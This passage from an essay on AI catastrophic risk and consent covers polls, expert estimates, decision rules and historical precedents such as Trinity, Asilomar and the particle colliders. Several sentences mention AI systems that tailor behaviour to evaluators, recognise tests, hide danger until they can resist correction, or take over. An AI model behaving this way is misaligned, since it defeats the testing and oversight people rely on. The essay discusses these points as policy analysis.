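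The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used the second figure to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But that 95% includes the 31% of respondents who asked for neither maximum speed nor a prohibition. The same poll found 73% in favour of slow, heavily regulated development and 64% in favour of an immediate pause. At least 37% must have supported both, so neither figure shows that respondents preferred one plan to the other.

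In the Future of Life Institute's (2025) full results, respondents' top three choices for who should decide were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth. Many Americans seem to prefer leaving the decision to competent outsiders to making it themselves in a referendum.

### American polls in 2026

Pollsters have since asked Americans many similar questions, and three surveys were about the pace of AI. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers a survey from February, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an Economist/YouGov poll from May. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of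 2.9 points.

Other surveys asked about extinction or superintelligence. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. In September, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported on a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 30 September. At the end of October, Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported on voters' attitudes to companies that build superintelligence.

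| Subject of the question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 63% in February, 71% in May, 64% in September | Pew Research Center, Tech Newsday, Labow |
| Independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% in favour | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| A bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence | 68% of voters in favour | Common Dreams |
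| Companies building superintelligent AI | Over half of voters opposed | Mousicos |
| Humanity going extinct because of AI | 27% of voters think it likely | Jain |
| The two most important political issues | 6% of voters include AI | Jain |

Survey answers are most consistent on the pace of AI. Different pollsters, using different samples over seven months, all found that more than six in ten Americans think AI is moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view, and only 8% of all adults thought AI was moving too slowly. A company would therefore be wrong to claim that the American public supports going faster.

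The results provide much less evidence about how much risk people would accept. None of them gives a probability of catastrophe that respondents would tolerate for a stated benefit, which is what Bostrom's and Jones's models calculate. Häggström predicts that if people were asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, most would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He may well be right, but he cites no survey. The Future of Life Institute's poll used the condition "proven safe", which doesn't specify a probability either, and no test could show that a system meets it if it means zero risk.

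The election Häggström hopes for also looks distant. Hardly any voters rank AI among their main concerns, and a quarter of voters think AI is likely to end humanity but still don't treat it as a top issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

### Why an opinion is not informed consent

Small choices by pollsters can change a survey's results. In Pew's survey, 63% said the pace of AI was "too quickly" and 16% were not sure. Leaving out the people who were not sure would have raised the 63% to 75%. Naming AI in a question about extinction can also suggest the answer, so the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years and counts how many mention AI.

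Similar questions also produce different results. In March, Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported a Gallup survey in which just under 40% said AI does more harm than good. Gallup's earlier surveys let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which may explain much of the gap. Eight days after Common Dreams reported that 68% of voters backed a pause, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* ran with a headline saying that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Someone could consistently hold both views, since a pause is temporary, but a legislator would need to know which one voters meant.

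A patient who tells a pollster that she approves of surgery has not agreed to an operation, however well the question is worded. Consent requires a specific proposal and an understanding of its risks, and it has to affect what happens next. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) place surveys on the fourth of eight rungs of a well-known ladder of citizen participation. This rung is "consultation", where the people consulted have no power over the decision. That is true whether an AI company or a university collects the public's input.

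More information does not necessarily solve the problem, because it matters who provides it. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. An audience at an optimist's talk would have heard different arguments, and anyone designing a consent procedure would have to decide who gets to speak.

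All of these recent polls are American, and opinion elsewhere may differ. Tahaei and colleagues describe a 2021 survey, conducted before ChatGPT's release, of 10,000 people in eight countries. It found widespread support for AI development, along with worries about jobs, isolation and threats to humanity. They also reviewed 44 papers based on public surveys about AI. Only six had any authors from the Global South, and 38 had been designed without feedback from participants. Survey questions written in one country may mean something different to people in another. There is hardly any evidence either way about Häggström's world majority.

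### Using AI as a form of consent

More than a billion people use AI, and a company might treat that use as consent. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) distinguish explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent. Using AI would have to count as tacit consent. Locke thought that anyone who travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws. David Hume replied that a man carried onto a ship asleep does not accept the captain's authority by staying aboard when the only way to leave is to jump into the sea.

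AI users are in a worse position than Hume's sleeper, because closing an account does not take them out of danger. Even if two billion people used AI and their use counted as consent, six billion others would still bear the risk.

People who use AI do not seem to think they have agreed to its risks. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users are worried about AI, almost the same share as among Americans generally. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that use had increased while opinions of AI had worsened. Many people use AI because their employer expects it or because their classmates use it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), based on a survey of 960 people in the United States, concludes that people can be competent with these tools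 and still be unaware of potentially harmful ways companies develop them.

People's use of AI shows that they find it valuable, and that value belongs in the calculation of benefits. Users may also have accepted some ordinary risks of the product, such as a wrong answer about a recipe.

### The case against majority approval

Even if everyone in the world voted on a launch, a majority could approve it at the expense of a minority. This is why van de Poel adds protections for vulnerable people to his approval condition.

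The launch that would add 20 years to every life, at a 30% risk of killing everyone, would raise life expectancy for anyone with fewer than about 47 years left. If people live to 73, the world average, that means everyone older than about 26, more than half of humanity. A ten-year-old with 63 years left would lose almost five years in expectation and could not vote. If only adults voted, and each voted for the longer life expectancy, roughly four in five would vote to launch, enough to meet even a two-thirds requirement.

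People also consider others when they vote, and many parents would vote for their children's sake. Polls also suggest that voters would be more cautious than this arithmetic implies. Young adults are the most negative about AI, which is consistent with the calculation. Semafor reports that nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good. But young adults have other reasons to worry, such as finding a first job.

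Majorities can also be wrong about the facts. Condorcet's theorem implies that if each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With 1,001 independent voters who are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right less than 0.1% of the time. Real voters influence one another, so the true figure would be less extreme, but nobody knows whether voters are more likely to be right or wrong about the safety of a new kind of AI.

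The last objection, from people who are sick, is that a vote counts a healthy person's mild unease as much as a dying patient's hope of a cure, and there are far more healthy people. A vote also takes time. If superintelligence could soon cure a disease that kills a million people a year, and a world referendum took two years to organise, two million people would die of the disease before the result was known.

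How much patients would lose by waiting for a vote on superintelligence depends on what AI can do for medicine without it. Hardin's announcement of the Statement recommends controllable AI tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. Companies could still build these tools under a ban on superintelligence. If the tools can find most of the cures, patients lose little by waiting. If they can't, some patients would die because healthier voters preferred to wait, and those voters would have to show that the danger to everyone else was large enough to justify those deaths.

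## Expert estimates and decisions when the probability is unknown

Voters who ask dying patients to wait for safer AI owe them some estimate of the danger, and a company that asks everyone else to accept that danger owes them one too. Many experts have offered estimates, ranging from under 1% to over 50%, but nobody can show which are closest to the truth.

### What experts estimate

For the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. They asked 1,321 of them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial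 intelligence at 10%*.

Two newer panels asked about other outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Experts answered separately for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

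*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the results of a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when nobody, including the US president, can stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thinks many people would probably die in one. Days later, speaking as a private citizen, he said that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%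 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

The table also includes results from a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite. Superforecasters are people with strong records on short-term predictions. The figures are medians, except for the Delphi panel's, which is a mean, and Christiano's, which is his own estimate.

| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
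|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| Experts assuming slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% |
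| Experts assuming rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% |
| Delphi panel (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | By 2030 | 21.5% |
| Paul Christiano (Constantin) | AI takeover | Within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined, and the highest figure is for the mildest outcome. In the Delphi study, a cyberattack that cost $120 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Even assuming rapid progress, they gave only a 5% chance that one will kill more than a tenth of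 humanity by the same date.

The Delphi panel may also be biased towards worry, since some members volunteered and each rated only risks in their own field. The panel thought practical, cost-effective precautions would lower the 21.5% to about 12%, so its estimate depends partly on how careful the members expect companies and governments to be.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, gives no overall probability that humans will lose control of AI. Some experts think such a loss is implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. According to the report, they disagree because they have different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

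Estimates also go out of date quickly. Christiano said his view had changed partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. The researchers who answered in 2023 had not seen comparable results.

### Why nobody can check the estimates

There are no past cases of superintelligence to check the estimates against, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check them. Before the 1945 atomic test, physicists could calculate whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but AI researchers have no comparable theory to calculate from.

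Even Christiano's one-year forecast will be hard to judge. If estimates of 10% and 0.1% for the yearly risk seem equally believable now, then after a year without a takeover, the 10% estimate would still have a 47% chance of being the right one, because it also implied a 90% chance of a safe year. Superforecasters have done well on questions that resolve within months or a few years, which is weak evidence that they can forecast accurately as far ahead as 2100.

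The answers also depend on the wording of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked a different group of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control AI, the median rose to 10%. Both figures can't be right, since failures of control are only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. In another study they cite, members of the public gave answers about existential risk from AI that differed almost a million-fold depending on how they were asked. But as AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out, the researchers' medians stayed between 5% and 10% across four versions of the question, so their answers were not random.

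Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that existential risk scenarios can be neither proved nor disproved. They criticise speculative calculations of tipping points and want researchers to study the conditions that a catastrophe would require, such as how much of society's infrastructure a few companies control. Regulators could observe those conditions, but a regulator who has to decide about a release next month still needs to judge how likely the scenario is.

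Asking AI systems does not help either. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the expert surveys, so a reader could mistake their agreement for a consensus. About a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

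### What this does to the aggregate test

The launch that would add 20 years to every life has a break-even risk of one third. The average person would gain 19.4 years in expectation if the risk were 1%, but lose 10 if it were 50%. Some informed people give the first estimate and others the second, so the company cannot decide whether to launch by adding up benefits and harms.

The benefits are uncertain too. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast that US life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. If everyone alive gained those ten extra years, the highest risk worth taking would be 20%, compared with 97% using Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years.

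The institute's two surveys allow the test to be applied to one panel's forecasts. Rapid progress raises the median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe this century from 2% to 10%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the extra eight percentage points would take an average of 3.2 years from the 40 that the average person has left. If it killed a tenth of humanity, the loss would be about four months. Ten extra years of life would easily outweigh either loss. But someone who is 40 today will not be alive in 2100 to benefit from most of the improvement. If people now alive gained only two years on average, that would outweigh the loss in the milder case but not in the case of extinction. These sums are rough, because the median answers to different questions may not be consistent with each other, but they show that agreement on the probability would not settle the argument.

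Medical benefits also take years to confirm. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 is the large, late trial that regulators usually require before approval, and many drugs fail it. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. So a company releasing a model today cannot yet know how many patients its earlier models have saved. Delaying the release could still harm patients, because a drug found a year later may also be approved a year later.

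The median expert in the institute's survey expected tuberculosis, malaria and HIV/AIDS to cause 500,000 deaths in 2050 under rapid AI progress, compared with 1.65 million under slow progress. Forecasters also pointed out that people die of tuberculosis and malaria largely because of poverty and weak health systems, so much of that benefit would depend on clinics and incomes as well as on new drugs.

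### Choosing with one number, or with none

A company that doesn't know the probability can still use its best guess. Defenders of this approach argue that nobody can avoid guessing, because anyone who launches when the break-even risk is one third is acting as if the risk were below one third, whether or not they write down a figure.

But someone has to combine many estimates into one, and the method can determine the result. If one expert says 1% and another says 70%, their ordinary average is 35.5%, which is too high to launch. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 13%, low enough to launch. A single number also hides how much people could still learn. A 5% risk that engineers have measured for decades and a 5% average of widely differing estimates look the same in the calculation, although another year of research would be worth far more in the second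 case.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, doesn't require probabilities. If launching could end in extinction and waiting could only mean more years of ordinary disease, maximin favours waiting. The economist John Harsanyi objected that people who followed this rule could never cross a street. They would also have to reject a launch that cured every disease at a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. Maximin may not favour waiting if a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity before the launch, because the worst outcomes of launching and waiting would then be equally bad.

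Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it reasonable only when people have no reliable probabilities, the riskier options threaten something intolerable, and people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. The first two conditions hold for AI, since nobody has reliable probabilities and extinction is intolerable. But the third fails for a dying patient, who cares a great deal about the possible gains.

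Another approach is to work with the whole range of estimates. Philosophers call these imprecise probabilities. For the launch with 20 extra years, a company would consider every risk from 1% to 50%. It then needs a further rule for choosing, and the rules disagree:

- If the company judges each option by its worst expected result, it should not launch, because at a 50% risk people lose 10 years.
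- If it minimises the largest regret it could have, it should launch, because holding back costs people 19.4 years if the risk is really 1%.
- If it may choose anything that is best on some estimate in the range, it may do either.

The choice of experts also matters. If a company dismissed everyone with an estimate above one third as an alarmist, all the remaining experts would support the launch. If it used Kauk's 241 language models as its experts, the middle 90% of their estimates would also fall below one third.

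### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and environmental regulators have a rule for scientific uncertainty, the precautionary principle. As Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) describe it in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, people should not postpone preventive measures against serious harm just because the science is incomplete, if delay could have irreversible consequences. They argue that the principle obliges states to act against the possible risk of extinction from AI.

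This is a good answer to a company that tells regulators to wait for proof of danger. But it doesn't determine how much regulators should do, because a week of extra testing and a century-long ban are both preventive measures.

A stronger version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this version forbids everything, because precautions carry risks too. If a ban on superintelligence might lead to millions of deaths by delaying cures, the principle forbids both the ban and the launch. Regulators who think it gives clear guidance are usually considering only one of the risks.

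Sunstein proposed a narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). When regulators cannot assign probabilities to potentially catastrophic outcomes, they should take precautions against the worst of them, while considering what the precautions cost and whether they create new dangers. The principle removes the paralysis in ordinary cases. For example, a regulator could require an AI company to test a model for a month, because the delay might do some harm but would not be catastrophic.

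The principle is much less useful when catastrophe is possible on both sides. Christiano, for example, wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He fears that if they slowed down later for safety reasons, an adversary could steal their work and race ahead. Supporters of a fast launch argue that superintelligence could prevent wars and pandemics. Regulators would have to judge which of these scenarios are plausible enough to count, so they would again have to consider how probable each one is.

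### Keeping options open

Extinction is irreversible, while a postponed launch can still go ahead later, so there is a reason to wait if people expect to learn something useful. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, but the risk of extinction is either 1% or 50%, with equal chances, and a year of research would reveal which. Launching now gives the average person 44.7 expected years. Waiting, and launching only if the risk turns out to be 1%, gives 49.7. People who die during the year lose their chance of the extra 20 years, but this lowers the average by at most two months, so waiting is clearly better.

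The entire advantage depends on the research. If the company learned nothing from it, people would die because of the delay and the company would face the same choice. The research may also mislead. Häggström worries that a model may recognise a test, and Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. If a dangerous system passed every test that a safe one passed, the results would make the company more confident without helping it tell whether its own system was safe.

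People can learn some of a technology's effects only by using it, which creates what the technology scholar David Collingridge called the control dilemma. They can still change the technology early on, before they know its effects, but by the time they know them, they may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology in small steps, drawing on Karl Popper's advice to reform society piecemeal so that mistakes stay small enough to correct. Small steps give little protection against a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction.

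Governments face the same problem when they write rules. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if governments wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may happen first. A temporary rule with a fixed review date keeps more options open than a permanent one, provided the government reviews it.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

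A 5% probability of extinction is within the range of probabilities that surgeons and soldiers deal with. But some people put the risk from AI far lower, and any one release may add even less. Expected value calculations become hard to trust when they multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

The difficulty is greatest for people who count future generations. If humanity could have 10 quadrillion descendants, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would mean ten million lives lost in expectation, more than in most wars. No evidence could decide between claims about chances that small. Someone could therefore demand a ban on a new spelling checker by making up a one-in-a-billion way it might end the world, and a company could demand to launch its system at once by claiming a one-in-a-billion chance that it would save humanity.

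Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of vast outcomes override everything else. One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men did not worry about. But a company could stay under the cutoff by dividing its plans into small steps. If each of 1,000 releases carried a risk of one in 20,000, every release would pass, but the total risk would be almost 5%. Applying the cutoff to the whole series prevents this, though someone then has to decide which releases belong to the series.

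Another remedy is to cap the badness assigned to any outcome. Beyond a certain point, extra deaths then make a disaster count as almost no worse, which is hard to accept on behalf of the extra people who die.

At the researchers' median estimate of 5%, the risk of AI killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 400 million expected deaths. That figure doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or assumptions about future generations, so concern based on it isn't fanaticism, though critics sometimes accuse everyone who worries about AI of that.

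### What consent, review and voting cannot supply

Fair procedures depend on information too, so insisting on them may not avoid these problems, even though a vote or a review doesn't require anyone to calculate expected lives.

Informed consent is the clearest case, because nobody can describe an unknown risk. People sometimes agree to such risks anyway. In 2006, six healthy men in London agreed to take an experimental drug called TGN1412 at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had proved safe in animals. Within hours of taking it, all six were critically ill with failing organs, though they survived. Nobody had been able to warn them of a reaction this severe.

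It is reasonable to say that the volunteers consented to uncertainty itself if they understood how little anyone knew and could easily refuse, and if the trial put nobody else in danger. An AI company could likewise tell people that experts put the risk of extinction anywhere from under 1% to over 50%. Many would understand this and refuse, but they would still be exposed if the company went ahead.

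Outside reviewers usually know less than the developer. Bengio and colleagues note that companies keep much of what they know about training data, internal tests and safety problems to themselves. Full access would close that gap, but reviewers still could not determine the true risk. According to the same report, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviour. Outside review is still valuable because it can catch errors and wishful thinking.

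Voting doesn't establish how large the risk is either. If citizens voted to accept a 1% risk of extinction in return for 20 more years of life, nobody could tell them whether a particular launch met that limit. The Delphi experts exchanged reasons over three rounds and still disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, and ordinary voters are unlikely to do better.

A rule of "no release until proven safe" avoids estimating the risk but may never allow a release. If 35 similar releases all go well, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that the risk per release is below about 8%. Showing in the same way that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million releases without a catastrophe. Engineers can certify aircraft without millions of test flights because they understand why wings break. Until researchers understand AI systems that well, requiring proof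 amounts to banning releases for an unknown length of time, and supporters of the rule should defend it as a ban.

### The burden of proof

Procedures can still settle what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The burden of proof determines who loses if neither side can make its case. In the United States, a drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A company that sells a herbal supplement usually doesn't have to, and to remove the product, regulators must show that it is unsafe. A herb with inconclusive evidence can therefore be sold as a supplement but not as a medicine.

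The same would be true of the AI launch with a break-even risk of one third and estimates from 1% to 50%. The launch is blocked if the company has to show that the risk is below one third, and can go ahead if a regulator has to show that it is above. There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the company, which creates the risk, profits from the launch and has the best information. The main objection is that a delay also harms patients, who did nothing to create the danger.

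A regulator could place the burden of proof on a company without demanding certainty. It could require the company to show by several independent methods that the risk is probably below a stated limit, and could raise the standard for more capable systems. A company might be able to meet this requirement, unlike a demand for zero risk.

Procedures can also force disclosure. Some of the uncertainty about AI comes from missing science, and some comes from companies keeping their test results secret. A law can't do much about the missing science, but it can require companies to publish failed tests, report accidents and let outsiders examine their most capable internal systems. If a company had to disclose that its staff thought the risk was 20%, the people exposed to that risk would learn something important, even if the staff were wrong.

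Setting a standard of evidence also requires someone to decide which mistakes are worse. Any standard will sometimes lead to a dangerous system being deployed and sometimes to a safe one being blocked, and making one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot decide whether evidence is strong enough without considering how serious a mistake would be. A company that sets its own standard makes that judgement for everyone else. A legislature or an elected regulator would at least have to answer to some of the people who bear the consequences.

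Defenders of fast release can reply that this only moves the disagreement to who should carry the burden of proof. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% will want regulators to carry it, and someone who puts it at 50% will want the company to. Each will expect the other's procedure to produce the wrong result. Neither procedure is neutral, because under deep uncertainty the outcome depends largely on who carries the burden.

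The reply is right about that, but people can sometimes agree on who should decide without agreeing on the answer. Two neighbours who dispute a boundary can accept the same judge, even though each expects to win. They are more likely to agree on a judge before they know how the judge will rule and before either has built a wall on the disputed land.

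## Earlier decisions to run risks on everyone's behalf

In July 1945, scientists on the American atomic bomb project tested the first bomb in the New Mexico desert. Three years earlier, some of them had asked whether such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and they answered the question among themselves. No outside judge could have ruled on the project's risks, because almost nobody outside it knew that it existed. Later decisions about genes, particle colliders, viruses and the climate were more open, though never to everyone at risk.

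### The Trinity test

The physicists feared that the bomb's heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make the surrounding air fuse too. Hans Bethe's calculations in 1942 persuaded most of his colleagues that this could not happen. The best-known written analysis, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the test, though Häggström implies that it was written before the test.

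In the report, which Los Alamos has since released, the three physicists compared how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would radiate that energy away. Where they did not know a value, they assumed the more dangerous one. The losses still always exceeded the gains, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at temperatures far higher than the bombs then planned could reach. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the fire to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

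The only figure for the risk came later, in a 1959 interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that it had turned out slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent, who discusses the interview in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), could not see how anyone had calculated the figure. Bethe told him through a colleague that Compton had made it up and that it was "far, far too large". With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to 6,900 expected deaths.

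Compton weighed this risk against losing the war. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test, so the comparison no longer applied by then. The United States was still fighting Japan, and the test went ahead.

Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists had ever told civilian leaders about the question. The army did not warn families living within 20 miles of the site, and fallout landed on their farms. Congress did not extend compensation to people in New Mexico until 2025.

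The physicists were right that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1979 two scientists calculated that even the oceans would ignite only if they contained 20 times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb. But weapons scientists sometimes made serious mistakes. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in the lithium fuel. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

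### The pause on gene splicing

Biologists in the early 1970s had no comparable theory for calculating the risk of their experiments. They had learned to move DNA between organisms, and Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

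About 140 scientists met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with a few lawyers and journalists present. Nobody could say how likely a disaster was. The scientists ranked experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched each rank with precautions, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They put off the most dangerous experiments and voted by a large majority to resume the rest. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experiments continued without causing harm.

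Asilomar shows that people can make a cautious decision without an estimate of how likely harm is, if they can start small and tighten or loosen the precautions as they learn. The scientists there were also deciding about their own work. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private.

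Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave the public a larger role. When Harvard planned a new gene-splicing laboratory in 1976, the city council halted the riskier work and appointed a panel of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business. After months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the research proceed with somewhat stricter safeguards than NIH required, and the council agreed. Barnett predicts that a citizens' panel on AI would reach a similar result, but the Cambridge residents had the power to refuse.

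The NIH rules are still in force, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes some requirements for low-risk research.

### Colliders and the "comfortable margin"

In 1999, newspapers asked whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could destroy the Earth. The main worry was a hypothetical particle called a strangelet, which might convert any matter it touched into more of itself. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to investigate, and a second group, with members at the European laboratory CERN, published its own analysis.

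Both groups had strong theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist. Cosmic rays also cause similar collisions in space, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars are not vanishing, so the groups used this evidence to calculate upper limits on the risk. On its most cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven panel could say only that the chance of catastrophe over ten years was below about one in 10,000, which it said left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel removed the phrase, lowered its limits about tenfold and declined to say what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had approved the collider based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

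The second group's main limit on the risk was one in 50 million over ten years, or one in 500 million a year. The group concluded that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) repeats Kent's correction that this limit is consistent with a high probability that the collider would destroy the Earth within that time. If the yearly risk were exactly at the limit, the probability would be 63%.

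Kent also multiplied the ten-year limit by the six billion people then alive, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, the leader of CERN's safety panel, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent has the better argument, although 120 is an upper limit and he accepts that the true risk may well be zero.

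For comparison, Kent looked at British rules for radioactive waste, which reject any yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to everyone alive gives a maximum yearly risk of about one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). Counting future generations lowers it to 10⁻²². No AI company could show that its system met either limit, and the collider physicists couldn't have done so by pointing to the Moon's survival.

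Some officials preferred an "asteroid test", under which a risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse those deaths by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. Bostrom's argument about daily deaths is stronger than the asteroid test because superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths, whereas a collider does nothing to stop asteroids.

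Kent concedes that the benefits of physics might justify a small risk, but the physicists claimed that the risk was negligible, and nobody at Brookhaven had argued that the benefits justified it. He wanted society to agree on a limit before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he also asked for someone to play devil's advocate and search the safety case for mistakes. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations is badly wrong, and in those cases the real risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from possible mistakes.

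The Brookhaven collider began operating in 2000. Before CERN opened a larger collider in 2008, five physicists, most of them from CERN, reviewed its safety, and a committee of outside scientists endorsed their conclusions. Opponents went to court in Hawaii and Europe, but no judge stopped the CERN collider.

### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

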